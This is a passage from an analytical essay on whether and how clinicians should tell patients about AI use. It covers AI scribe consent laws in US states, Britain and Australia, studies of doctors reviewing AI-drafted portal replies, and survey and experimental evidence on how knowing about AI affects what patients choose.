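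HIPAA gives patients access to their "designated record set," which includes the records a provider uses to make decisions about them. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* advises hospitals to state in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts belong to that set. A policy may not be enough, because McDermott warns that the recording could become part of the record by default if a busy doctor puts off finishing the note knowing the recording is available.

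The comparison with handwritten notes is not very convincing. A recording contains the patient's words, whereas doctors' notes contain their own thoughts and aren't sent to a company that might keep them for a month or a year. The recording is also the best evidence of whether the note is accurate and whether anyone asked for consent, which is what Saucedo disputes. The hospital has a reasonable interest in deleting audio quickly, since deleted audio can't leak. But a patient who asks for a copy before the deletion date isn't asking the hospital to keep the audio longer. Patients could also offer to record the visit themselves, though in Washington the doctor would have to agree, because state law requires everyone in the conversation to consent.

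### Rhode Island's notice law

Rhode Island became the first state with a law specifically about AI scribes when its governor signed one on June 22, 2026. According to the text reproduced by the law blog Data Protection Report, health care providers and facilities that use AI to document visits "shall notify patients of the use of AI for that sole purpose" and must then review the documentation for accuracy. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026) required only notice when it was introduced in February, and the duty to review was added later.

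Several reports say the law also lets patients opt out, and JUCM's *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws* says providers must offer an opt-out process. The enacted sentence contains no such requirement. The mistake probably comes from the law's sponsor, Senator Pamela Lauria, who said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that patients would "have the option to opt-out". She may have meant that patients who know about the scribe can ask the doctor to turn it off. They can, but this law doesn't require the doctor to agree.

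The law still matters, because Rhode Island otherwise requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, so a doctor could record without telling the patient. It doesn't specify how or when to give notice, so a sign at the reception desk may be enough. It also doesn't cover AI that reads X-rays. Like California's law on AI-written messages, it regulates a use of AI that patients can more or less see.

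### Recorded therapy

The rules are stricter for therapy. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record sessions, which worries patients and practitioners. Rhode Island passed a separate law on AI in mental health care in the same month as its scribe law. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, a licensed professional who uses AI for supplementary support in a recorded or transcribed session must first tell the patient in writing that AI is involved and why, and get written consent. The professional also may not use AI to decide on treatment.

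If a patient in Rhode Island talked about depression with a family doctor using an AI scribe, the doctor would therefore only have to notify the patient, while a therapist using one would need the patient's signature.

Illinois passed a similar law in August 2025. Before using AI to help with a session they record or transcribe, therapists there must also tell the patient in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and get the patient's consent. Consent must be specific, and the patient can withdraw it. Accepting a broad set of terms does not count, so a line in the intake paperwork would not be enough.

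### Britain and Australia

Professional regulators in Britain and Australia expect clinicians to ask for consent, whatever the type of visit. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to explain a recording's purpose and to record only with consent or some other valid authority. It wrote this guidance before AI scribes existed. In the survey of British general practitioners described earlier, more than a third of scribe users didn't routinely seek consent.

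Ahpra, the Australian regulator, tells practitioners to get informed consent before using AI that records a consultation and to note the patient's answer in the record. It also warns that recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime, since recording laws vary by state in Australia, as they do in America.

### What patients agree to when they know more

The study by Lawrence and colleagues gives the best evidence on how much patients' consent depends on what they are told. The researchers observed and interviewed 18 clinicians trying out AI scribes at NYU Langone Health in New York in 2024. They also surveyed 103 of the health system's patients who said they had encountered an AI scribe.

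Patients first read a short description of the tool, and 84 of them (82 percent) agreed to its use. After they read a longer version with details about the AI's features, data storage and a company's involvement, 57 (55 percent) agreed, about a third fewer.

The details in the longer version changed enough answers that Findley and colleagues would probably call them material. Patients received these details together, so nobody can tell which ones put them off. The company's role is a likely reason, since 59 percent did not want the scribe's maker to have their data. But the usual kind of scribe can't work unless its maker processes the audio.

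Nearly all the patients (96 to 98 percent) said that where the audio went, how it would be used and who could hear it were important to their decision. With a scribe present, 35 percent said they would censor what they shared about mental health, 41 percent about sexual health and 52 percent about illegal activity. A patient who hides drug use from a doctor may get a dangerous prescription, so the scribe could affect these patients' care after all.

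The survey has limits. The patients were young, with an average age of 37, more than 80 percent had a college degree, and all had joined a paid research platform. They also answered the question in an app, which is different from answering a doctor.

Patients refuse far less often in real visits. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused across more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe. Kaiser told patients in standard ways, such as signs or a spoken explanation. Patients may have refused so rarely because they trusted their doctor and didn't mind, or because they didn't notice the sign, knew little about where the audio went, or felt unable to object. One doctor in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" All of these reasons probably play a part, and the Kaiser figure can't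 separate them, but it does suggest that hospitals have little to fear from asking.

### Asking every time or asking once

Many clinicians would rather have patients sign one general consent form at registration. Visits are short, and properly explaining data storage could take several minutes. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, participants wanted a standard consent process so that the burden wouldn't fall on each clinician at each visit. Doctors also benefit from AI scribes. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of 263 clinicians in six health systems, in which burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 52 to 39 percent after 30 days of using a scribe.

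A single form also spares patients the pressure of refusing a doctor in person, and it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to ask. In California, a doctor who forgets could expose the hospital to a $5,000 claim for each patient not asked.

Ashoo argues against this solution in *The General Consent Trap*. Hospital executives had told him they would simply add a line about the scribe to their standard intake paperwork. He calls this a legal trap, especially in emergency departments. A patient with chest pain may see a doctor before signing anything, and one who does sign is unlikely to read the line about AI.

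General forms also fail outside the emergency department. The man with pneumonia may have signed his in January, and he can't tell from it whether the app is on in June. His daughter never signed one. He might also let a scribe record a conversation about his lungs but not one about his drinking. Lawrence and colleagues recommend separating consent to scribes from general consent to treatment, and suggest that patients could accept a scribe for some kinds of visit and refuse it for others.

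But a spoken question at each visit isn't enough by itself either. It leaves little time to explain the facts that changed so many answers in New York. And if the courts accept the patients' reading of California's confidentiality law, a hospital would need written authorization that specifies the company and how long the permission lasts, so a spoken yes to the recording would not be enough.

The best approach is to do both, which is also what Lawrence and colleagues favor. The clinic would send the details before the visit, including the company's name, how long it keeps the audio and whether it uses the audio to improve its products. Reception staff could answer questions and note refusals, so that nobody has to say no to the doctor. The doctor would then need only a few seconds:

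> I'd like to use the app we wrote to you about, which records our visit and helps me write my notes. Is that all right with both of you? I can turn it off at any time.

If either of them declines, the doctor carries on without the note-taker, as CTRC's script also provides. CTRC's guide includes a sample sentence for recording in the chart that the patient was informed and gave verbal consent before the visit began. Given the allegations against Sharp, the doctor should enter that sentence only after the patient has answered, and the software should never add it automatically.

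## Whether a clinician's review makes disclosure unnecessary

People who disagree about disclosure often agree that a clinician's review lowers the need for it. Hatherley, in arguing against a general duty to disclose, assumes that a clinician weighs the software's output, and Mello, Char and Xu treat a tool as less risky if a clinician will probably catch its mistakes. California's notice law exempts reviewed messages altogether, as if the text then became the provider's own. AI-drafted replies to portal messages are a good test of that idea, because the patient may be reading the software's sentences under the doctor's name.

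### From the patient's question to the doctor's reply

Patients wrote 153 percent more messages to their providers in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Hospitals hope that AI tools that draft replies will help doctors keep up. The best-studied tool is part of the record system made by Epic, which also makes the MyChart portal. About 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using it by September 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Critics bristle over creating MyChart messages with AI*).

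When the man with pneumonia asks about stopping his tablets early, the tool sends his question, his earlier messages and information from his record to a language model, which drafts a reply that imitates his doctor's style. The doctor sees the draft alongside the patient's question and can click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply" (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*).

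Doctors ignore most drafts. In early pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, average use was no higher than 20 percent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate, 19.4 percent, among 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. Using a draft means only starting from it, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them.

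At one site in the review by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5 percent of drafts and sent 2.6 percent with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out more or less as the software wrote them. All these figures come from tools that ran on GPT-4, and doctors may well accept more of what newer models write.

### The case for an exemption

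The doctor who sends the reply is responsible for it. If it gives the patient bad advice, he can complain about her or sue her as if she had written it herself, and blaming the software would be a poor defense. Doctors have also long sent patients text they didn't write, such as stock paragraphs and replies prepared by a nurse.

A notice on every edited message would also tell patients very little. It would be the same whether the doctor kept only the sign-off from the AI's draft or sent the draft after a glance. Patients who saw it under every message couldn't tell which had happened, and would probably stop reading it.

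The exemption may even protect patients by giving clinics a reason to keep a clinician involved. Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024) describes the messages that still need a disclaimer as "unvetted". A California clinic can avoid the disclaimer by paying a clinician to read the messages first, and it would have less reason to do so if reviewed messages needed one too.

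### The case against

The doctor's responsibility for a message is no reason to leave out a notice, because she is just as responsible for a message that carries one. Her responsibility also helps the man mainly after something has gone wrong, whereas a notice might prompt him to question an odd answer before he acts on it.

The argument from incentives works only if clinics have to review messages properly. California's law sets no standard for how carefully a provider must read a message, so a clinic could claim the exemption even if the provider skimmed it for five seconds.

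When the man gets a reply under his doctor's name, he will assume that she thought about his question and decided what to tell him. If she only skimmed a draft and thought it looked fine, he is wrong, even if every sentence in the draft is true. This is close to the deceit that Ursin and colleagues saw in undisclosed diagnostic AI, except that here a doctor has at least seen the text.

Much therefore depends on how well doctors review drafts.

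### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

The most direct test is a simulation that Biro, Handley and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes it. Twenty practicing primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies to common patient questions. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

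- a typo in the name of a drug;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the child's reply. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterward, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

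Editing is also poor evidence of review. At least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counted edited messages as properly reviewed would have accepted their messages.

The experiment was small and the patients were fictitious. Doctors might take more care with patients they know, though at work they would also be tired and behind schedule. The reported figures don't compare these doctors with doctors writing from scratch, some of whom might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The doctors also had to deal with every draft, while doctors at work can ignore the bad ones. The result is still a serious problem for a rule that relies on review, because these doctors had no other task.

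### Review in everyday use

In practice, clinicians do seem to discard many bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's record system. It found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians were especially likely to discard drafts that answered only part of the question, greeted the patient by the wrong name or contained another patient's data.

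Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. These included failing to send a patient for urgent care and failing to say what to do if things got worse. The evidence is thin, because the checker found only 36 errors in the used drafts and its detailed labels matched a physician's on just half of 100 test messages. Clinicians may also have fixed some of the errors before sending the messages.

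But the pattern makes sense and fits the simulation, where the two most dangerous drafts left out something urgent. Suppose the man's message about his tablets also mentions that one calf is swollen and sore, which could mean a blood clot. If the draft correctly tells him to finish the tablets but doesn't mention the leg, his doctor could check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

Studies of how long doctors spend on messages give some reason to think they do more than click "send" on AI drafts. In a trial at UC San Diego, which Hu and colleagues include in their review, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. In examples from the trial, doctors kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. In the New York study, clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from a draft and 355 seconds when they started from scratch,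 according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. If most of them had approved drafts at a glance, the saving would probably have been more than 24 seconds.

*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarizes a study in which clinicians replied faster but did as much after-hours work as before. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can leave doctors with more editing to do. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which physicians' edits took the most time per message when the message interpreted clinical information, though frequent small edits about scheduling took more time overall. So doctors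 seem to put the most effort into an individual message when a mistake could do the most harm. But editing time is only indirect evidence of good review, because a doctor can spend minutes improving a draft without noticing what it left out.

Doctors may also review drafts less closely as the drafts improve. Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 sound drafts had led the doctors in their study to pay less attention. Today's models probably make fewer errors than the ones in these studies, but a doctor who has just approved two hundred good drafts has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. Hospitals also buy these tools to save time, and the easiest way for a doctor to save more time is to read less carefully.

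### Who patients think wrote the message

Patients can't reliably recognize AI-drafted text. In one study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, 392 members of the public judged whether a person or a chatbot had written a reply. They were right about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The best evidence on whether patients mind AI-drafted portal messages comes from an experiment at Duke University's health system.

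Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, invited 2,511 members of Duke's patient advisory committee to take part in late 2023, and 1,455 did. Each was sent three invented exchanges over three weeks. One was about a prescription refill, one about a drug's side effect and one about a scan that might show cancer. The researchers randomly varied two other things:

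- **The text.** Either physicians had written the reply, or GPT-3.5 had written it and physicians had made minimal changes.
- **The label.** The reply was attributed to AI, attributed to the doctor or left unlabeled. Some labels were deliberately false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the attribution.

Participants preferred the AI's text, rating it 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But regardless of who wrote the reply, participants were 0.13 points less satisfied when it was labeled as written by AI than when it was labeled as written by the doctor, and 0.09 points less than when it had no label.

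These differences are small. Seventy-eight percent were satisfied with replies labeled as AI, compared with 82 percent for those labeled as the doctor's and 81 percent for unlabeled ones. The researchers found no significant interaction between text and label, so their average effects can be roughly added. An AI reply labeled as AI would still score about 0.17 points higher than a doctor's reply labeled as the doctor's. A hospital that worries about satisfaction therefore has little reason to hide that AI wrote a good draft.

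Participants rated unlabeled replies about the same as those labeled as the doctor's. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise, though they didn't ask participants what they had assumed. If they are right, a hospital that says nothing leaves patients with a belief it knows may be false.

The experiment's AI label presented AI as the author, and participants never rated a reply labeled as drafted by AI and edited by their doctor, though real replies are often a mixture. Participants were also older and better educated than those who didn't respond, and they were judging invented messages. As of April 2025, Hu and colleagues had found no pilot study that asked patients who had actually received AI-drafted replies.

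The same question had drawn public attention in January 2023, when Rob Morris, co-founder of the online mental health service Koko, wrote on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support messages written with the help of GPT-3, under human supervision. Recipients rated these messages more highly than ones people wrote alone. But Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped, the approach "didn't work", because simulated empathy felt empty. Koko dropped the feature. After critics accused it of experimenting on vulnerable people, Morris said that users had known about the feature and had opted in.

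Morris gave no figures for how far people's opinions fell, so the Duke experiment is much better evidence. It found only a small drop, with no sign that the drop depended on how serious the topic was. But Duke's patients were asking for information or a prescription, while Koko's users wanted comfort from another person. Medical messages often contain some of both. Fox News quoted Tom Detner, a Denver patient who received an AI-generated message that included the line "I'm glad to hear that your neck pain is improving." He thought it "sounded exactly like" his doctor. A doctor can check a dose against the record, but only she can say whether she is glad that his neck is improving, and the trial at UC San Diego suggests that doctors tend to leave such pleasantries unchanged.

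### What hospitals tell patients

Hospitals that use the same Epic tool have made different choices. In The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024), officials at several health systems acknowledged that they didn't tell patients when messages contained AI-generated text. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors*, a secondhand account of that reporting, names NYU Langone, Stanford and the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. These hospitals may have changed their practice since, though California's exemption would let Stanford continue to omit disclosure from any message that a clinician reviews.

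UC San Diego Health's notice reads, "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the health system's leaders argued that AI-assisted replies may differ noticeably from a doctor's usual style and lead patients to doubt that they are authentic. That argument gets weaker as the tools get better at imitating each doctor, but patients who can't tell the difference need a notice more.

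Duke chose its wording by asking patients in its experiment to rank five possible statements, and 893 did. The favorite, which a third ranked first, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke's researchers said they were putting it into use. Its popularity doesn't show that it informs people well, since the team had written all five statements to make patients comfortable with the tools. "Written by Dr. T." overstates the role of a doctor who only approved a draft, and "automated tools" could mean a spell-checker. UC San Diego's statement describes the source of the text more accurately, but it also avoids the word AI and would be false whenever a physician sent a draft without editing it.

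Detner's message also ended with a line saying that it had been automatically generated and that his doctor had edited it. Detner was glad of the openness, but doctors in that Colorado health system could delete the line. A doctor might reasonably do so after rewriting the whole draft, but could also do so to keep the patient from knowing.

### Review that could justify silence

A doctor's review can replace a notice about AI if it ensures that she considered the patient's question and that the reply is her answer, as the patient would naturally assume. Who wrote the first draft matters much less.

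For that, the doctor should read the man's message and the relevant part of his record, and decide what to tell him, before she looks at the draft. She is then far more likely to notice that the draft ignores his swollen calf. The software could hide the draft until she asks for it.

The clinician should also make the final changes herself, or reread the whole reply if the software makes them. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes editing AI drafts directly and sometimes telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations, work a patient would reasonably think his own doctor had done.

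Finally, the hospital needs evidence that its clinicians catch mistakes. It could repeat the planted-error test with its own staff and tool, and have someone check a sample of sent replies for omissions. All this may use up most of the time drafting was supposed to save. A hospital that can't spare the time can still use the tool, but it shouldn't treat a clinician's signature as proof of review.

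Where a hospital lacks that evidence, it should add the notice. It needn't add one to every message that began as an AI draft, because record systems can log which replies did and how much of the draft remains. The notice could appear automatically when the software wrote most of the text, but not when the doctor has largely rewritten it or the message only confirms an appointment. Doctors could avoid the notice by rewording a few sentences, so removing it should require more than light editing. For the man with pneumonia, this would be enough: "AI drafted much of this reply, and I reviewed it before sending. If I've missed anything you asked about, please write back or call."

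## Whether knowing about AI would change what patients choose

Under the reasonable-patient standard, patients must be told a fact only if it matters to a decision about their care. A notice under a portal message can be useful without meeting that standard, since the patient may have nothing to decide. Findley and colleagues predicted that AI use would meet it because knowing about AI would change many patients' decisions, and researchers can test that prediction.

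Much of the evidence cited to show that knowing about AI would change patients' choices doesn't measure those choices. Patients may want to know about AI and still choose the same care. Mello, Char and Xu argue that many patients would think differently about care guided by AI. They cite surveys in which 60 percent of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. These surveys measured attitudes, not what the same people would do when ill. Even if some patients would choose differently, it doesn't follow that doctors owe them the information.

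### What patients want to know

The fullest recent evidence on what Americans want is a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted between June 22 and 28, 2026. In that survey, 72 percent said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care, 16 percent called it somewhat important, and 7 percent called it not too or not at all important (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). A majority in every age, gender, education, and racial or ethnic group called it extremely or very important.

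Pew also asked half the sample whether a provider should tell them about six particular uses:

| Use of AI | Should tell me | Need not tell me | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during a visit | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
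| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People care more about AI that affects medical decisions, but more than half also want to be told about AI scheduling software, which can hardly affect whether anyone agrees to an operation. Wanting to know about AI is therefore poor evidence that it is material to a treatment decision.

The question also didn't require respondents to weigh disclosure against minutes of their appointment. In the wording it published, Pew Research Center (2026) asked only whether a provider or their office "should tell you", and a sign in the waiting room might have satisfied many respondents. In the questions it has released, Pew didn't ask whether people would choose different care.

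Many people don't know whether AI has been used in their care. Sixteen percent said a provider had used it, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent weren't sure. Some of the 37 percent are probably wrong, given how many hospitals and doctors now use AI. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to report AI use than those with no education past high school (25 percent versus 11 percent), but they were just as likely to be unsure. Of the 607 people who said a provider had used AI, only 22 percent felt they understood very or extremely well how it was used.

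Fifty-three percent of respondents also said they had little or no say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 17 percent said they had quite a bit or a great deal. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, and 21 percent were comfortable with what they had. Those who wanted more say may support an opt-out, but they could also want a chance to ask questions. The patient advisers whom Stein and colleagues interviewed strongly favored disclosure but were close to neutral on opting out.

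An earlier national survey had similar results. For *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,021 US adults in the summer of 2023, after showing them a video about medical AI. About 63 percent said it was "very true" that being notified was important to them, and only 5 percent said it was not at all true. The average was 3.39 on a four-point scale, compared with averages of about 3.1 in an earlier study that used the same scale to ask about notification when people's health information or tissue samples are used. The 2023 questions were worded too differently from Pew's to show whether the wish to know has grown since.

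Black respondents in the 2023 survey were somewhat less keen on notification than white respondents, and in the 2026 survey white adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want notification about scans, diagnoses and lab results. These results are awkward for Bridges, who would have doctors warn patients of color in particular. Neither survey explains the gap. Platt and colleagues suggest that notification may be necessary but not sufficient. That seems plausible, since patients who doubt a hospital will treat them fairly may not expect much from its notices.

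### A specialist or a machine

In early 2021, Robertson and colleagues used YouGov to survey people who were asked to imagine that a primary care doctor suspected they had either leukemia or sleep apnea. Respondents had to choose between a referral to a human specialist and one to a clinic where a machine would do all the analysis. Insurance would cover only one of the two, and the patient would pay the same for either. In results weighted to match the US population, 52.9 percent chose the specialist and 47.1 percent chose the machine.

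The odds of choosing the machine rose by 48 percent when the doctor said that studies had proved it more accurate than specialists. For someone who was evenly torn, that would raise the chance of choosing it from 50 to about 60 percent. The odds rose by 25 percent when the doctor said he had been recommending Med-X to all his patients and the nurse had already found appointments. Whether the disease was leukemia or sleep apnea made no significant difference, so these results don't suggest that AI is material only when the disease is deadly.

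The researchers were most surprised that people were no more accepting of AI when the doctor promised to explain the result and incorporate it into his own opinion. They had expected people to accept AI more readily as one input to a trusted doctor's decision. If people don't distinguish between AI used this way and AI used alone, a clinician's involvement would do less to make AI immaterial than Cohen and Hatherley suppose. But the doctor's promise was one sentence in an invented case, so this is a weak test of how a relationship with a real doctor would affect people's acceptance of AI.

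Before the experiment, the same team interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona. Most said they would rely heavily on their doctor's guidance about AI but would still generally want to know when it was used. The team thought this suggested that the use of AI was material to informed consent. The interviews don't establish this, for the same reason that Pew's figures don't. The experiment is better evidence, at least for autonomous AI. Its participants split almost evenly between a specialist and a machine, so a clinic can't safely assume that a patient would have accepted the machine if told about it.

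An older experiment by Longoni and colleagues came closer to real behavior by letting people sign up for a free stress diagnosis, though that is a small decision. When a human would make the diagnosis, 40 percent enrolled, compared with 26 percent when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same (summarized in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*).

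### A doctor who uses AI

Most patients never face a choice between a doctor and a machine, because the doctor uses the machine. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, ran the experiment that best fits this situation, because one group heard nothing about AI, as most patients do now. In June 2024 they showed 1,762 US adults an invented Doctor M, who had average experience with their illness. They then measured how inclined people were to seek the doctor's help, on a scale from 0 to 1:

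- 0.63 if the description said that Doctor M didn't use AI at all;
- 0.50 if it didn't mention AI;
- 0.34 if Doctor M used AI to a moderate extent;
- 0.30 if Doctor M used it extensively.

Telling people about moderate use lowered their inclination by 0.16, or about two-thirds of a step on the five-step answer scale. The pattern held across age, gender, education and political party. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* also found people less willing to book an appointment with a doctor described as using AI, even if only for administration.

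The description probably exaggerated the effect, because its example of AI was "ChatGPT" and it left out why the doctor used it and whether it worked. Many people would imagine a doctor typing their symptoms into a public chatbot. Telling patients that a tested program had checked their X-ray before a radiologist read it might produce a much smaller drop, or none.

In a Chinese experiment from the summer of 2025, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026, *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*) asked 2,790 people to imagine consulting a family doctor with 15 years' experience about a persistent headache. The scenarios varied how much the doctor relied on AI, and participants rated their willingness to stay with that doctor from 1 to 7. The average was 5.94 when the doctor used no AI. When the doctor used a general-purpose language model, the average was 5.24 if the model only organized records, 5.19 if it suggested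 a diagnosis that the doctor insisted on checking, and 4.16 if the doctor followed the model's plan completely.

The large drop at the end supports the view that disclosure should depend on the tool's role. It may also reflect dislike of a doctor who defers to anyone, which the study can't rule out because no group saw a doctor who simply adopted a colleague's plan. Even after the drop, the average stayed just above the midpoint. Participants passed the survey link on to people they knew, and two-thirds were women, so the figures may not represent China as a whole.

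Other studies find that many patients prefer care that uses AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62 percent of some 12,600 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to assist diagnosis, and 71 percent said they would often or always prefer such facilities. Among patients who said they knew nothing about AI, only 46 percent felt positive. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, includes nine studies that asked patients about a doctor alone, AI alone or both together. Most patients preferred both. In one of these studies, 83 percent of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening.

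These results are less contradictory than they look, because the cancer patients compared the options side by side and could see that AI was used in addition to the doctor, while Doctor M's patients might have thought it replaced some of the doctor's effort. A fact can also be material because it attracts people. Information about AI-assisted screening is as useful to a patient who would travel to a hospital that offers it as to one who would avoid it, and Shaw and colleagues had already suggested that doctors might need to say when they are *not* using AI.

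### Which details change the choice

Once patients know that AI is involved, what they learn about it can matter a great deal. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI model would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two visits, six times over. Every visit involved AI, and the researchers randomly varied the details. The figures below show how far each detail raised the chance that people would choose a visit:

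| Detail | Compared with | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
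| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

A notice that says only "we use AI" leaves out everything in this table. Patients would have to guess how well the tool performs and whether anyone checks it, the two things that affected their choices most. This favors Kiener, who wants doctors to say how AI might be wrong, over Rodriguez, whose rule would require only an acknowledgment.

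Warning patients about bias may not change their choices. In one comparison, people were no less likely to choose an AI trained on "a disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset" than one whose training data wasn't mentioned. They may have assumed the unmentioned data was just as skewed, or not realized that skewed data could make an AI worse at diagnosing a rash on darker skin. A clinician who wants a patient to consider such a fact would have to explain how it could affect their care.

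Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found similar priorities among 340 US patients who compared labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, a provider's oversight and evidence that the app improved on usual care each raised acceptance by 13 to 18 percent. Details about data privacy mattered less. This seems to conflict with the New York study of AI scribes, where far fewer patients agreed after reading about data storage and the company's role. However, the smartwatch labels varied only whether patients had to opt in or out of data sharing, and people probably mind an app that monitors their heartbeat less than one that records private conversations with their doctor.

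### Prostate patients in Liège

Most studies so far have asked people to imagine being ill. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) instead surveyed 51 men with localized prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. The questionnaire described a proposed tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and MRI scans to assess whether a man needs a biopsy. Seventy-one percent agreed that AI could improve prostate cancer diagnosis, but only 45 percent wanted such tools used in their own diagnosis. Another 45 percent were uncertain, and 10 percent didn't want them.

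The researchers then spoke with 16 patients in focus groups and interviews. Many didn't think a doctor always had to mention AI. The man who compared his physician to a plumber saw no benefit in knowing, because he trusted the physician. Others wanted to know so they could understand their illness or feel in control, and one said that collecting information himself reassured him. Those men might choose the same care after hearing about AI.

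One patient linked knowing about AI to choosing treatment, which is the connection consent law requires. He wanted to know so that a patient could say whether he trusted the AI, and could decide whether to have an intervention "depending on whether AI comes into play or not." AI would be a material fact in the ordinary sense for him, but not for the man with the plumber. Sixteen volunteers from one hospital are not enough to show how common either view is, but their differences show why a doctor can learn little about an individual patient from an average.

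The 11 physicians in the study were divided too. Some thought telling patients respected their autonomy. A radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports less clear. Several physicians worried about tools that flag harmless spots, since patients who see such a finding might want further tests they don't need.

### What a court could take from this

*Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI* (Park, 2024) reports a study designed around the legal test. In June 2022, 1,000 South Koreans read invented cases in which a doctor recommended either a needle biopsy for possible thyroid cancer or open surgery to check for pancreatic cancer. Either a radiologist or an AI tool had read the scan. Participants rated how important various facts were to their decision about the procedure, on a scale from 1 to 7.

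In the biopsy case, people rated whether the doctor had used AI at 5.66 on average, and whether the doctor had consulted a radiologist at 5.38. When a radiologist had read the scan, people rated the procedure's short-term effects on their quality of life, which doctors routinely disclose, at 5.68. Park concludes that doctors should disclose AI use in diagnosis, and that comparing AI to a colleague doesn't justify staying silent about it.

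The comparison with short-term effects is a good argument, but the ratings don't clearly separate what matters from what doesn't. People rated almost everything above 5, including the radiologist's involvement, which doctors often don't mention and which nobody thinks the law requires them to. If a rating of 5.66 makes the use of AI material, 5.38 probably makes the radiologist's involvement material too. The 0.28 difference suggests that people see AI as somewhat more worth mentioning than a colleague's involvement, but hardly as a different kind of fact.

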